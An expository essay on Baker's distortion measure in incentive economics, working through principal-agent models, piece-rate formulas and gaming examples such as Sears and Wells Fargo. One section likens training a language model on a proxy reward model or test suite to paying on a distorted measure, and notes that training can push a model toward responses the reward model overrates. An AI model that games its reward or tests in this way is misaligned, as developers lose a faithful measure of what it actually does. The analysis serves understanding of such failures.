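# Baker's distortion measure and the alignment between a reward signal and what it stands for

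## Rewarding a measure instead of the goal

In the economics of incentives, distortion is how differently a worker's actions affect a performance measure and the goal it stands for. The economist George Baker developed the idea in two models, published in 1992 and 2002. They address the problem that an employer who wants to reward good work has to reward something countable, which is seldom exactly what the employer wants. Developers who train AI models to earn a high score face a version of the same problem.

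A firm that wants profit employs a salesperson. The firm is the principal, who wants something done, and the salesperson is the agent, who acts and collects the reward. The firm doesn't see most of the work, so it pays for results. The profit from one person's sales is hard to work out because it depends on discounts, delivery costs, returns and whether the customer comes back next year, but the revenue is on the invoice. The firm therefore pays a salary plus five cents for every dollar of revenue. Revenue is the performance measure, profit is the true value, and the five cents are the piece rate, the pay per unit of the measure.

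This arrangement can go wrong because revenue also changes for reasons outside the salesperson's control, such as a competitor closing or a recession beginning. This variation is called noise. Most people are risk-averse, meaning they would accept a somewhat lower wage to avoid an income that fluctuates, so the firm has to offer more on average to keep a salesperson whose pay is noisy. The arrangement can also go wrong because the salesperson can raise revenue in ways that don't increase profit, such as cutting prices. Economists had a good theory of noise well before they had a good theory of this second problem.

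### The trade-off between risk and incentives

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gave the theory of noise its standard form. An agent chooses an action that the principal cannot see. The action and chance together produce a sum of money, which both can see and which they divide by a rule fixed beforehand. In the salesperson's case, this assumes that the firm can base pay on profit itself. An agent who did not mind risk could then bear all of it, and the problem would disappear. A risk-averse agent would prefer a steady wage, but a steady wage gives no reason to work hard. The best contract therefore gives up some of the agent's insurance to get some effort. It falls short of the first-best, the outcome the parties could reach if rewarding true value did not expose the agent to unwanted risk.

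A simple version, which Gibbons (1996), in *Incentives and Careers in Organizations*, sets out in general form, shows the trade-off in a few lines. Let the agent's effort be $a$ and the value it produces $y = a + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$ (the average squared size of the swings). Pay is $s + by$, a salary plus a piece rate $b$. Suppose that effort costs the agent $a^2/2$, so that each further unit is harder than the last, and that bearing the risk costs $\tfrac{1}{2} r b^2 \sigma^2$, where $r$ is the agent's degree of risk aversion. One more unit of effort earns $b$ and costs $a$, so the agent stops at $a = b$. Pay only moves money between the two parties, and their joint gain is

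$$b - \tfrac{1}{2}b^2 - \tfrac{1}{2} r \sigma^2 b^2,$$

which is largest at

$$b = \frac{1}{1 + r\sigma^2}.$$

The agent should keep half of each extra dollar of value if $r\sigma^2$ equals 1, and a quarter if it equals 3. If there is no noise, or the agent is not risk-averse, the agent should keep the whole dollar and in effect buy the business from the principal for a fixed fee, because risk is the only reason to lower the piece rate.

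On this account, a performance measure is evidence about effort, and improving it means removing noise. Holmström proved that any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off. His Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives an example from insurance. If a householder's precautions can prevent a break-in but don't affect how much a burglar takes, the break-in itself contains all the information about the householder's care. The insurer should then charge a fixed deductible for a break-in and cover the rest of the loss, whatever its size. By similar reasoning, a firm whose salespeople all face the same recession can compare them with one another to filter its effect out of their pay.

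The theory predicts that piece rates should be lower where results are noisier, but the evidence for this is poor. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, collected eleven studies of executives and related pay schemes. Three found the predicted relationship, three found the reverse and five found none. Three studies of sharecroppers also found the reverse, with farmers keeping a larger share of the crop where returns were more variable, although Gibbons cites an older study of the American South in 1910 that supports the prediction. Prendergast's explanation is that a firm working in unfamiliar conditions does not know what its agent ought to be doing, so it leaves the decisions to the agent and pays for results. As Prendergast acknowledged, this explanation requires good measures of results. Prendergast (1999), in *The Provision of Incentives in Firms*,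 did find considerable evidence that people respond to performance pay, but less evidence that firms design it as the theory predicts.

### Precise measures and bad results

Gibbons gathered several cases that are harder for the theory, in which people responded strongly to a measure and the firm regretted it. The food company Heinz paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year, and the managers produced steady growth by shifting the dates of shipments and paying for services before receiving them. At the eyewear company Bausch & Lomb, where a bonus often required double-digit growth, more than half a million pairs of sunglasses recorded as sold turned up in a Hong Kong warehouse. Sears paid the mechanics in its auto-repair shops based on the profit from repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs, and Sears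 abolished the commission in 1992 as California officials prepared to close its auto-repair shops across the state.

Some of the trouble at Heinz arose because the bonus had a threshold, which gave managers a reason to move earnings between years. The Sears scheme, as Gibbons describes it, was an ordinary commission with no threshold, and the mechanics still cheated. Their commission was based on a kind of profit, but it left out the harm to a repair shop when customers stop trusting it.

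Gibbons saw no necessary role for risk aversion in any of these cases. Nor is it needed to explain the case of Wells Fargo, which Holmström discusses in his Nobel lecture. The bank set sales goals for its branch managers and measured their performance daily, and some of them opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The sham accounts brought in about 2.6 million dollars. The bank paid 185 million dollars in penalties, and Holmström judged that the damage to its reputation was far more costly. A count of new accounts contains very little noise, so anyone who treated it as true value in the formula above would conclude that the bank should have paid more per account.

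Management scholars named this problem well before economists modelled it. In 1975 Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", an essay with examples ranging from politicians and soldiers to doctors, professors and the directors of orphanages. Kerr put much of the blame on a fascination with objective criteria and on the attention given to highly visible behaviour at the expense of the rest of a job. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, admitted with some embarrassment that the classic economic model "cannot even express Kerr's title". In that model $y$ stands for everything the principal cares about apart from wages, and the contract pays on $y$, so what is rewarded and what is hoped for are the same thing.

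Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, gave the agent more than one task, so that the work being rewarded could differ from the work the employer wanted. Their leading example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher can drill the basic skills that the test covers or encourage curiosity and clear writing, and time spent on one is time taken from the other. Rewarding scores makes the teacher work more, but it also shifts that work towards the test. If the unmeasured part of the job matters enough, the best contract can be a fixed wage with no reward for scores, however accurate the scores are. This helps to explain why so many employees receive plain salaries. It also fits a finding, which Holmström and Milgrom cite, that electronics firms tend to employ their own sales staff rather than use independent representatives when some aspects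 of selling are hard to measure. In their main model, much of the problem still comes from noise, because the neglected task is the one with the noisy measure. But they noted, crediting Baker, that the problem can remain even when the agent is indifferent to risk.

### Gradients, angles and correlations

A measure can mislead even without noise. Suppose the salesperson can spend an extra hour looking for new customers, which adds 300 dollars of revenue and 200 dollars of profit, or offering discounts to existing customers, which adds 400 dollars of revenue and no profit. Each figure is a marginal response, which is how much a quantity changes when the agent does slightly more of some action. A quantity's gradient lists its marginal responses to every action. In hundreds of dollars, with looking for customers first and discounting second, the gradient of revenue is $(3, 4)$ and the gradient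 of profit is $(2, 0)$.

Baker's later model uses the cosine of the angle between two arrows to express how well a performance measure is aligned with true value. A list of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow, with the first number giving the distance across and the second the distance up. Profit's arrow, (2, 0), lies flat, and revenue's, (3, 4), climbs steeply. The cosine of the angle between them is the sum of the products of their matching entries, $3 \times 2 + 4 \times 0 = 6$, divided by the product of their lengths. Revenue's arrow has length $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ and profit's has length 2, so the cosine is $6/10$, or 0.6, and the angle is about 53 degrees. A cosine of 1 means that two arrows point the same way, 0 means that they are at right angles, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions.

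If the discounts are deeper, so that each hour of discounting loses 150 dollars of profit, profit's gradient becomes $(2, -1.5)$ and the sum of products is $6 - 6 = 0$. For every three extra hours of searching and four of discounting, the proportions in revenue's gradient, a salesperson brings in 2,500 dollars of revenue and no profit. Lowering the commission reduces the wasted effort but doesn't eliminate it. Adjusting the commission rate can compensate for a change in the length of revenue's gradient, such as when the firm starts counting revenue in cents, but it can't change the gradient's direction.

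Covariance and correlation describe whether two quantities rise and fall together from one occasion to the next. Suppose that over three months revenue is 8, 10 and 12 thousand dollars and profit is 1, 2 and 3 thousand. The revenues differ from their average by −2, 0 and 2, and the profits by −1, 0 and 1. Multiplying these differences month by month and averaging the products gives a covariance of $(2 + 0 + 2)/3$, or about 1.33. Its size depends on the units, so statisticians divide it by the standard deviation of each series (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, here about 1.63 and 0.82). The result is the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1 and is exactly 1 in this example.

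The perfect correlation between revenue and profit does not make revenue a good measure of profit. Suppose the salesperson did identical work in all three months while the number of shoppers in town grew. The correlation then reflects only the change in shoppers, and it can't be used to predict what another hour of discounting would do. Gibbons, following Baker, gives the example of a company's accounting earnings and its share price. Both rise and fall with the business cycle and so may correlate closely, yet a manager paid on earnings has reason to neglect work that benefits the company only in the long run. Correlation becomes useful again when it compares marginal responses instead of totals, as in Baker's 1992 result.

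### The same problem in training a language model

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible responses to a prompt, and researchers call a model in this role a policy. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as adjusting the policy to raise the average score of its responses. The model generates responses, a scorer gives each one a number, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This cycle then repeats. The scorer may be a reward model, a second language model trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). In mathematics and programming, it may be an automatic checker, which can compare an answer with the known solution or run a program through a suite of tests (*Soft-SVeRL*, 2026).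 Each adjustment follows the policy gradient, which lists how much the average score changes with a small change in each parameter. The gradient is an arrow like those in the sales example, but with a very large number of entries. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that developers cannot access the true reward, Kerr's B, and train on a proxy reward, his A, instead. The developer is the principal and the model is the agent, although the model, unlike a human agent, receives no wage and needs no insurance. A test suite may give the same result every time it runs on the same program and still cover only the behaviour its writers thought to test.

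A commission on revenue and a reward model's score can therefore fail for different reasons, noise or misdirection, which need different remedies. Averaging over more months or more scores reduces noise but does not change the direction of the gradient. How could a principal who cannot observe true value directly tell which problem its measure has?

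## Baker's 1992 model: an agent who knows more than the principal

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, separated the two problems by assuming a risk-neutral agent, one who is indifferent between a steady income and a fluctuating one with the same average. Noise in pay then causes no loss, and in Holmström's theory a principal with such an agent reaches the first-best. Baker showed that the principal generally does not reach it when pay depends on something other than true value and the agent knows more about the work than the principal does.

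### The contract and the order of events

The agent chooses a level of effort, $e$. True value, $V(e, \varepsilon)$, depends on that effort and on the state of the world, $\varepsilon$, which covers everything else that matters, such as which customers are ready to buy or which line of research is promising. The principal cannot write a contract that pays on $V$. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) gives the usual reason, that an employee's contribution to a firm is too complex and subtle for a court to verify. A court can verify a cruder performance measure, $P(e, \varepsilon)$, such as the number of units sold, so the contract pays a salary plus a piece rate, $s + bP(e, \varepsilon)$.

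The two parties sign the contract before either knows the state, although both know how likely each state is. Only the agent then learns the state, and the agent decides how hard to work. Autor (2003), in *Lecture Note*, depicts the principal as absent at this point. The agent cannot back out if the state is bad.

$V_e$ and $P_e$ denote the marginal effects of effort on value and on the measure. Both can differ from state to state. A technician who hears a machine begin to fail knows that $V_e$ is high today. The spread of $V_e$ across states measures how much useful information the agent has. If $V_e$ is large but constant, the agent should work hard and has no reason to work harder on some days than others.

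### Deriving the best piece rate

Because the units of a performance measure are arbitrary, Baker scales $P$ so that its average marginal response to effort equals that of value, $E[P_e] = E[V_e]$, where $E$ is the average over all states. If an extra week of research adds two patents and 20,000 dollars of value on average, each patent counts as 10,000 dollars. A piece rate of 1 then pays the agent what extra effort is worth on average, though $P_e$ and $V_e$ may still differ in particular states.

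Effort costs the agent $C(e)$, and each further unit costs more than the last. Having seen the state, the agent works until the pay from a little more effort just covers its cost:

$$b P_e = C'(e).$$

True value does not appear in this condition, so the agent has no reason to act on it, even if the agent knows exactly what the work is worth to the principal.

The principal sets the salary just high enough for the agent to accept the job. Since the salary has to make up for whatever effort the agent expects to put in, the principal ends up bearing the cost of that effort and wants the piece rate that makes the average of $V - C$ as large as possible. Let $e_b$ be the amount by which effort in a given state changes when $b$ rises slightly. Each extra unit of effort adds $V_e$ and costs $C'(e)$, so at the best piece rate the gains and losses balance:

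$$E\big[(V_e - C'(e))\, e_b\big] = 0.$$

Putting $bP_e$ in place of $C'(e)$ gives

$$b^* = \frac{E[V_e\, e_b]}{E[P_e\, e_b]}.$$

It remains to find $e_b$. Differentiating the agent's condition gives $e_b = P_e/(C'' - bP_{ee})$, where $C''$ is the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises and $P_{ee}$ is the rate at which $P_e$ itself changes with effort. The model treats the denominator as the same in every state, which is a Taylor approximation. It then cancels, leaving

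$$b^* = \frac{E[V_e P_e]}{E[P_e^2]}.$$

If the units of effort are also chosen so that both averages equal 1, the formula becomes

$$b^* = \frac{1 + \rho\,\sigma_v \sigma_p}{1 + \sigma_p^2},$$

where $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_p$ are the standard deviations of $V_e$ and $P_e$ across states and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. As Autor points out, $b^*$ is the coefficient from a regression of $V_e$ on $P_e$ without an intercept. In other words, it is the slope of the best straight line through the origin for predicting one marginal response from the other.

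The piece rate can exceed 1. If the effects of effort on value and on the performance measure rise and fall together, but the effect on value varies more, the principal raises the rate to make the agent's effort vary more.

### The first-best needs matching responses, not matching totals

At the first-best, the agent works in every state until the marginal cost of effort equals its marginal value, $C'(e) = V_e$. Under the contract, the agent works until $C'(e) = bP_e$. With the scaling above, these agree in every state only if $b = 1$ and $P_e = V_e$ in every state. This condition applies only to marginal responses, so the totals $V$ and $P$ can still differ.

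Suppose a unit of a technician's effort always adds one dollar to value and one to the measure. Value also varies with the exchange rate, and the measure varies with the weather, which is independent of the exchange rate. The technician works equally hard in every state, so the correlation between value and the measure is zero. Paying on the measure at a rate of 1 still achieves the first-best, even though a principal with years of records could conclude that the measure was useless. The swings in value do no harm because the technician can do nothing about them. A risk-averse technician would dislike having pay depend on the weather but would not mind the exchange rate, which affects only the principal's income.

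The totals of the measure and of value can also be closely correlated even when effort raises the measure most in the states where it raises value least. The correlation can be almost as strong as the perfect one between revenue and profit when the number of shoppers grew.

### Why a correlation of minus one can still support a high piece rate

Baker gives an example with two equally likely states. In one, an extra unit of effort adds 5 to the measure and 10 to value. In the other, it adds 10 to the measure and 5 to value. The marginal responses have a correlation of −1, which might seem to call for a piece rate of zero, or even a negative one. The formula gives

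$$b^* = \frac{\tfrac12(10 \times 5) + \tfrac12(5 \times 10)}{\tfrac12(5^2) + \tfrac12(10^2)} = \frac{50}{62.5} = 0.8.$$

The principal uses the piece rate for two purposes, to get the agent to work at all and to work harder in the right states. A measure with these responses is as bad as possible for the second purpose. But effort is valuable in both states and raises the measure in both, so paying on the measure still gets the agent to work. A negative piece rate would make the agent do nothing. In the second form of the formula, the 1 in the numerator reflects the average effect of effort, and $\rho\sigma_v\sigma_p$ reflects its variation across states, which here subtracts only a ninth.

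If the cost of effort is $e^2/2$, as in the simple model of risk and incentives, we can see what the principal loses. The agent then chooses effort $bP_e$, and the surplus is value minus the cost of effort.

| Arrangement | Effort when $P_e = 5$, $V_e = 10$ | Effort when $P_e = 10$, $V_e = 5$ | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-best | 10 | 5 | 31.25 |
| Piece rate of 1 | 5 | 10 | 18.75 |
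| Piece rate of 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Piece rate of 1, agent does not know the state | 7.5 | 7.5 | 28.1 |

Lowering the rate from 1 to 0.8 gives up some useful effort in the first state to save a larger amount of wasteful effort in the second. The surplus rises only slightly, to 20, because the agent still works twice as hard in the wrong state. The principal would do much better with an agent who did not know the state, when the surplus would be 28.1. The agent's knowledge lowers the surplus because the measure's responses to effort in the two states are the reverse of value's. If they had matched, the same knowledge would have raised the surplus to 31.25.

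Correlation alone does not determine how good a measure is. Change the responses to 0 and 15 for the measure and 15 and 0 for value. The averages are still 7.5 and the correlation is still −1, but effort now raises the measure only when it is worthless to the principal, and the best piece rate is zero. With a quadratic cost of effort, the share of the first-best surplus that the principal can obtain is

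$$\frac{(E[V_e P_e])^2}{E[V_e^2]\,E[P_e^2]},$$

which is 64 percent in Baker's example and zero in this one. It is the square of a cosine, like the one in the sales example, except that the arrows here have an entry for each equally likely state instead of one for each action.

The negative correlation would be useful even to a principal who could observe effort. In the risk model, observing effort solves the problem, because the principal can pay for the right amount. In Baker's model, the principal still doesn't know what the right amount is on a given day. Autor describes a contract with two piece rates, one on the result that the agent's effort would produce on average and another on the difference between the actual result and that average. The best second rate is $\rho\sigma_v/\sigma_p$, which is −1 in the example. When an extra unit of effort adds 5 to the measure, 2.5 less than average,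 the agent earns $7.5 + 2.5 = 10$ for it. When it adds 10, the agent earns $7.5 - 2.5 = 5$. These amounts equal the value of the extra effort to the principal, so the contract reaches the first-best. A principal who sees only the measure has to use the same rate for both the average and the difference.

### Gaming as the use of private information

Gaming usually means exploiting the rules of a reward scheme at the expense of its purpose. In Baker's model it means, more precisely, that the agent uses private information to find the states in which the measure is easy to raise. Suppose an employer pays a scientist for patents. After signing the contract, the scientist learns whether the year's research is in an easy field or a hard one, each equally likely. An extra week of work produces three patents worth $5,000 each in the easy field, or one patent worth $25,000 in the hard field.

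The average week adds two patents and 20,000 dollars of value, so each patent counts as 10,000 dollars. The measure then responds to a further week of work by 30,000 dollars in the easy field and 10,000 in the hard one, while value responds by 15,000 and 25,000. The best piece rate is 0.7, or 7,000 dollars per patent. At that rate, the scientist in the easy field earns 21,000 dollars for a further week that is worth 15,000 to the firm, and so works too much. In the hard field, the scientist earns 7,000 dollars for a week worth 25,000 and works far too little. A fee of 5,000 dollars per patent would be right for the easy field and 25,000 for the hard one, but the firm doesn't know which field it is paying for.

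Baker and colleagues use a simpler version in which effort always adds the same amount to value and only the measure's response, $\mu$, varies, with an average of 1. On days when $\mu$ is near 1, work raises both. On days when it is near zero, good work goes unrecorded, and on days when it is much larger than 1, a little work produces an impressive record and not much else. With $\sigma_v = 0$ the formula reduces to

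$$b^* = \frac{1}{1 + \operatorname{var}(\mu)}.$$

This resembles the formula for a risk-averse agent, $1/(1 + r\sigma^2)$, but the reason for lowering the rate is different. The agent's effort varies with $\mu$, and because each further unit of effort costs more than the last, varying effort costs more than steady effort with the same average. The firm has to cover that extra cost in the salary. If $\mu$ is equally likely to be 2 or 0, the best rate is one half. The agent then works exactly as hard as the firm would like when $\mu$ is 2 and does nothing when it is 0.

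Doctors in hospitals have this kind of information. In the United States, public report cards rate hospitals on how their patients fare, and doctors know more about how sick a patient is than the analysts who compile the ratings. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, cite evidence that the report cards led providers to avoid sick patients or seek healthy ones, and that this left patients worse off. In their model, an agent games a fully disclosed pay formula by letting private information affect the choice of effort too much. A language model has no such private information when training begins, but if the errors in its reward model stay fixed, training can lead it to produce the kinds of response the reward model overrates.

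*Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues, 2007) calls this behaviour manipulation and distinguishes it from distortion. A pay plan is distorted if it gives the wrong weight to parts of the job from the start, whereas manipulation requires the agent to learn something after the plan is in place. By that definition, the 1992 model is mainly about manipulation, because the scaling has already removed any error in the average reward for effort. In both cases, though, the harm comes from a difference between the marginal effect of the agent's actions on the measure and their marginal effect on value.

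### Two firms that pay on revenue

Baker also applies the model to sales commissions, which show that the same measure can be undistorted in one firm and distorted in another. Suppose one firm sells a single machine at a fixed price and makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue. An hour of selling brings in far more revenue in some weeks than in others, and only the salesperson knows which weeks those are. Because profit is always a fifth of revenue, a 20 percent commission leads the salesperson to work longest in the weeks when selling is most profitable, so the firm gets the full benefit of the salesperson's knowledge.

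A second firm sells two products, with profit margins of 10 percent and 30 percent. An hour of selling brings in 1,000 dollars of revenue every week, but in half the weeks customers want only the first product, and in the other half only the second. The hour is therefore worth 100 dollars of profit in some weeks and 300 in others. The salesperson can see which kind of week it is, but earns the same commission in both and so works the same hours. With a quadratic cost of effort, the firm obtains 80 percent of the first-best surplus.

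The best commission in the second firm is also 20 percent, which is a piece rate of 1 after scaling. A firm therefore cannot tell from the best piece rate alone how distorted its measure is. The rate stays at 1 because the salesperson's effort does not vary, so lowering the rate would not reduce misdirected work. If the low-margin product brought in more revenue per hour but still less profit, the salesperson would work hardest in the wrong weeks, and the best rate would fall below 1.

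Baker also applied the model to relative performance evaluation, in which an agent's pay depends on results compared with those of colleagues. A risk-neutral agent doesn't need protection from shared luck, so the comparison matters only through its effect on $P_e$. Subtracting colleagues' sales from the agent's own leaves the marginal response unchanged unless the agent can affect colleagues' sales, in which case helping them lowers the agent's pay. Dividing by colleagues' sales can do harm even when the agent can't affect them. In a busy month, an hour of work sells twice as much, but colleagues also sell twice as much. The hour therefore adds no more than usual to the agent's relative score, so the agent has no extra reason to work harder when work is worth most.

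### Noise to the principal, opportunity to the agent

Two shops have takings that vary by the same amount from day to day. In the first, rain keeps customers away, but an hour of an assistant's attention adds the same sales in any weather. In the second, coachloads of tourists arrive on some days, and an hour of attention then adds four times as much in sales. The owner of both sees only the totals and might call all the variation noise.

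Gibbs and colleagues call the first kind uncontrollable risk and the second controllable risk. The assistant cannot control when the tourists arrive, but can see them coming and respond. The rain has no effect in Baker's formula because it changes the total but not $P_e$. The tourists do change $P_e$, so an assistant on commission will work harder when they arrive. This helps the shop if the extra sales are profitable, but hurts it if customers return most of the goods for a refund.

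Gibbs and colleagues conclude from the theory that pay should depend more strongly on performance where controllable risk is greater, because the firm wants employees to use what they know. This would help explain why studies so often fail to find lower piece rates in riskier work, and it is close to Prendergast's explanation. Baker's formula only partly supports the conclusion. Greater variation in $V_e$ raises the best piece rate if $\rho$ is positive. But the best piece rate falls if $V_e$ and $P_e$ start with equal spreads, both become more variable by the same proportion, and the correlation between them is less than perfect.

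### What the result depends on

The loss depends on the agent's private information. If the agent has to choose effort before learning the state, effort depends only on the average of $P_e$, which the scaling has made equal to the average of $V_e$. A piece rate of 1 is then the best possible, and the only remaining loss comes from nobody knowing the state when effort is chosen. A principal who learns the state afterwards can also recover some of the loss. Baker and colleagues consider a firm that can judge, once the work is finished, how easy the measure was to raise, and adjusts the piece rate accordingly. The firm is tempted to claim that the work was easy and pay less, so the arrangement works only if the firm values its reputation. Gibbs and colleagues expect promotions and raises to serve a similar purpose, since supervisors can withhold them if they discover that an employee manipulated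 the numbers.

The restriction to linear pay matters because a nonlinear scheme can sometimes achieve the first-best. In the example with responses of 5 and 10, the principal could offer a single bonus, slightly above 50, for reaching a measure of 50. The agent would then choose the first-best efforts, 10 in the first state and 5 in the second. But the scheme is fragile. If the measure's response in the first state were 4 instead of 5, reaching the target would take an effort of 12.5 at a cost of 78, which is more than the bonus, so the agent would do nothing. A piece rate of 0.8 would still produce an effort of 3.2. Ederer and colleagues defend linear pay on similar grounds, citing an argument by Holmström and Milgrom that finely tuned schemes can perform badly when their assumptions are slightly wrong.

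Targets also encourage gaming that linear pay avoids. Gibbons notes that an agent who has already passed a yearly hurdle has no reason to keep working. Autor cites Paul Oyer's data on two competing computer companies, Tandem and Stratus, whose financial years ended in different quarters. Each company's sales jumped at the end of its own year, which a shared business cycle cannot explain. Baker's result does not depend on this gaming, because the scientist in the patents example overworks the easy field even though every patent earns the same fee.

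Ederer and colleagues later proposed a different remedy, in which the principal keeps the agent uncertain about which of two linear pay formulas will apply. Their agent has two tasks, privately knows which is easier, and hedges by doing some of both. This works only if the agent is risk-averse enough. The risk-neutral agent of the 1992 model would respond to the average of the two formulas as it would to a single known formula.

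The Taylor approximation is the least troublesome assumption. It is exact if the cost of effort is quadratic and the measure rises in proportion to effort, as in the numerical examples here. Otherwise the earlier formula containing $e_b$ still holds, and states where the agent's effort responds most strongly to pay have more influence on the best rate.

The agent in these examples chooses only how much to work. A salesperson who can choose between finding customers and offering discounts may waste effort even if the firm knows as much about the market as the salesperson does. Baker's 2002 model shows how to measure that waste.

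## The angle between the measure and true value

In Baker's later model, the job consists of several tasks, and the firm has only one piece rate to reward them all. Baker (2000) used the model in a short article on how the characteristics of performance measures shape the incentives firms use, a pattern economic theory had not predicted well. A longer 2002 article, "Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts", treats distortion and noise together.

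The underlying mathematics comes from Feltham and Xie, who published it in an accounting journal in 1994. Gibbons (2009), in *Inside Organizations*, credits them with the basic model and Baker with enriching and applying it. Gibbons, Baker and Murphy (2022), in *From Incentives to Control to Adaptation*, recall that they did not know Feltham and Xie's model in 1991, when they built their work on Baker's first model. They say they would now start from Feltham and Xie's because it explains distortion more simply.

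### One piece rate for several tasks

Let the agent's efforts on the tasks be $a = (a_1, a_2, \dots)$. True value and the performance measure are

$$y = f \cdot a + \varepsilon, \qquad p = g \cdot a + \varphi,$$

where $f$ is the gradient of true value, $g$ is the gradient of the measure, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Both gradients are fixed, and both parties know them. The noise terms $\varepsilon$ and $\varphi$ average zero. Pay is $s + bp$, and effort costs the agent $\tfrac12|a|^2$, where $|a|$ is the length of the arrow $a$. This cost function makes all tasks equally costly and keeps them from interfering with one another. Without those assumptions the angle can mislead.

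One more unit of effort on the first task adds $bg_1$ to the agent's pay and costs $a_1$, so the agent stops at $a_1 = bg_1$. The same holds for every other task, which gives

$$a = bg.$$

The agent's effort vector therefore points in the direction of $g$, the vector for the measure, and the piece rate $b$ determines only its length. An agent paid the true value itself would choose $a = f$. The principal can get this result only if $f$ and $g$ point in the same direction, so that a single value of $b$ produces the right effort on every task.

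To see how much the principal loses otherwise, leave risk aside for the moment. The surplus can be rewritten as

$$f \cdot a - \tfrac12|a|^2 = \tfrac12|f|^2 - \tfrac12|f - a|^2.$$

The first term on the right is the first-best surplus. The second is the loss, half the squared distance between the efforts that the agent makes and the efforts that would be best. The principal should therefore choose the piece rate that brings the agent to the point on the measure's line nearest to $f$. A perpendicular dropped from the tip of $f$ meets the line at that point, where

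$$b^* = \frac{f \cdot g}{|g|^2} = \frac{|f|}{|g|}\cos\theta,$$

with $\theta$ the angle between the two arrows. By Pythagoras, the squared distance that remains is $|f|^2\sin^2\theta$, so the surplus is $\tfrac12|f|^2\cos^2\theta$. As in the 1992 model, the square of the cosine is the share of the first-best surplus that the principal can obtain.

In the sales example, with searching for customers first and discounting second, the gradient of profit was $(2, 0)$ and that of revenue was $(3, 4)$, in hundreds of dollars per hour. Suppose the cost of effort is also in hundreds of dollars. Ideally the salesperson would search for two hours and offer no discounts, for a surplus of 200 dollars. The best commission is $6/25$, or 24 percent. The salesperson then searches for 0.72 hours and spends 0.96 hours on discounts, which adds 144 dollars of profit and costs 72 dollars in effort. The surplus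 of 72 dollars is 36 percent of 200, and 0.36 is the square of 0.6, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

The commission brings in 600 dollars of extra revenue, and the 24 percent is the profit on each of those dollars. When there is no noise, the best piece rate for a measure is the value of one more unit of it once the agent is pursuing it.

The principal loses little surplus when the angle is small. At 10 degrees the principal gets 97 percent of the first-best surplus, at 30 degrees 75 percent, at 45 degrees 50 percent, and at 60 degrees 25 percent.

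### Noise as a second factor

A risk-averse agent also bears the cost of risk from the older theory, $\tfrac12 r b^2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is now the variance of $\varphi$, the noise in the measure. The noise in true value never enters the agent's pay, so it doesn't matter. With $a = bg$, the surplus at any piece rate is

$$b\,(f \cdot g) - \tfrac12 b^2\left(|g|^2 + r\sigma^2\right),$$

which is largest at

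$$b^* = \frac{|f||g|\cos\theta}{|g|^2 + r\sigma^2}.$$

If there is a single task and $f = g = 1$, this reduces to $1/(1 + r\sigma^2)$, the piece rate in the older theory of risk and incentives.

Putting $b^*$ back into the surplus gives $\tfrac12 (f\cdot g)^2/(|g|^2 + r\sigma^2)$. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, split this into three factors:

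$$\text{surplus} = \underbrace{\tfrac12|f|^2}_{\text{first-best}} \times \underbrace{\cos^2\theta}_{\text{distortion}} \times \underbrace{\frac{1}{1 + r\sigma^2/|g|^2}}_{\text{noise}}.$$

The second factor compares the best surplus from a risk-neutral agent with the first-best, and the third compares a risk-averse agent with a risk-neutral one. Baker proposed the cosine itself as the measure of alignment. Budde squared it, so the index runs from 0 to 1 and doubling it doubles the surplus. Squaring also discards the sign, which matters when the cosine is negative and the agent's efforts cannot be negative, because reversing the piece rate may then only lead the agent to do nothing.

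The noise factor depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, $|g|^2/\sigma^2$, which compares how strongly the measure responds to effort with how much it varies for other reasons. Counting revenue in cents instead of dollars multiplies both the response and the noise by 100, so the ratio stays the same.

The piece rate is a poor guide to the quality of a measure. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, point out that the best piece rate $b^*$ first rises and then falls as $g$ grows longer. It is low when the measure barely responds to effort, because a high rate would mostly expose the agent to risk, and low again when the measure responds strongly, because a low rate is then enough. For a perfectly aligned measure with $|f| = 1$ and $r\sigma^2 = 1$, the best piece rate is 0.4 whether $|g|$ is one half or 2, yet the principal gets 20 percent of the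 first-best surplus in the first case and 80 percent in the second.

### Does distortion matter more than noise?

Summarising Baker's 2000 article, Gibbons concluded that "alignment is more important than noise". This conclusion ended an argument about accounting earnings and share prices, which can correlate closely even though paying people on one leads them to neglect the other. Gibbons's later essay gives an extreme case where value is $a_1 + \varepsilon$ and the measure is $a_2 + \varepsilon$, so their gradients are at right angles and they are correlated only through the shared noise.

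The sentence needs more support as a claim about which problem causes the greater loss. Gibbons had assumed a risk-neutral agent, for whom noise causes no loss under any measure. Budde's formula, which allows for risk aversion, multiplies distortion and noise together and gives neither priority.

Suppose two tasks are equally valuable, so that $f = (1, 1)$ and the first-best surplus is 1. One measure has no noise but covers only the first task, $g = (1, 0)$. Its cosine with $f$ is $1/\sqrt2$, so the principal can get half the first-best surplus. At the best piece rate, which is 1, the agent does the right amount of the first task and none of the second. Another measure covers both tasks equally, $g = (1, 1)$, but has a noise variance of 2. If $r = 1$, then $r\sigma^2/|g|^2 = 1$ and the principal again gets half. At the best piece rate, which is now one half, the agent does half the right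 amount of each task. This produces a value of 1, and subtracting a quarter for effort and a quarter for risk leaves a surplus of one half.

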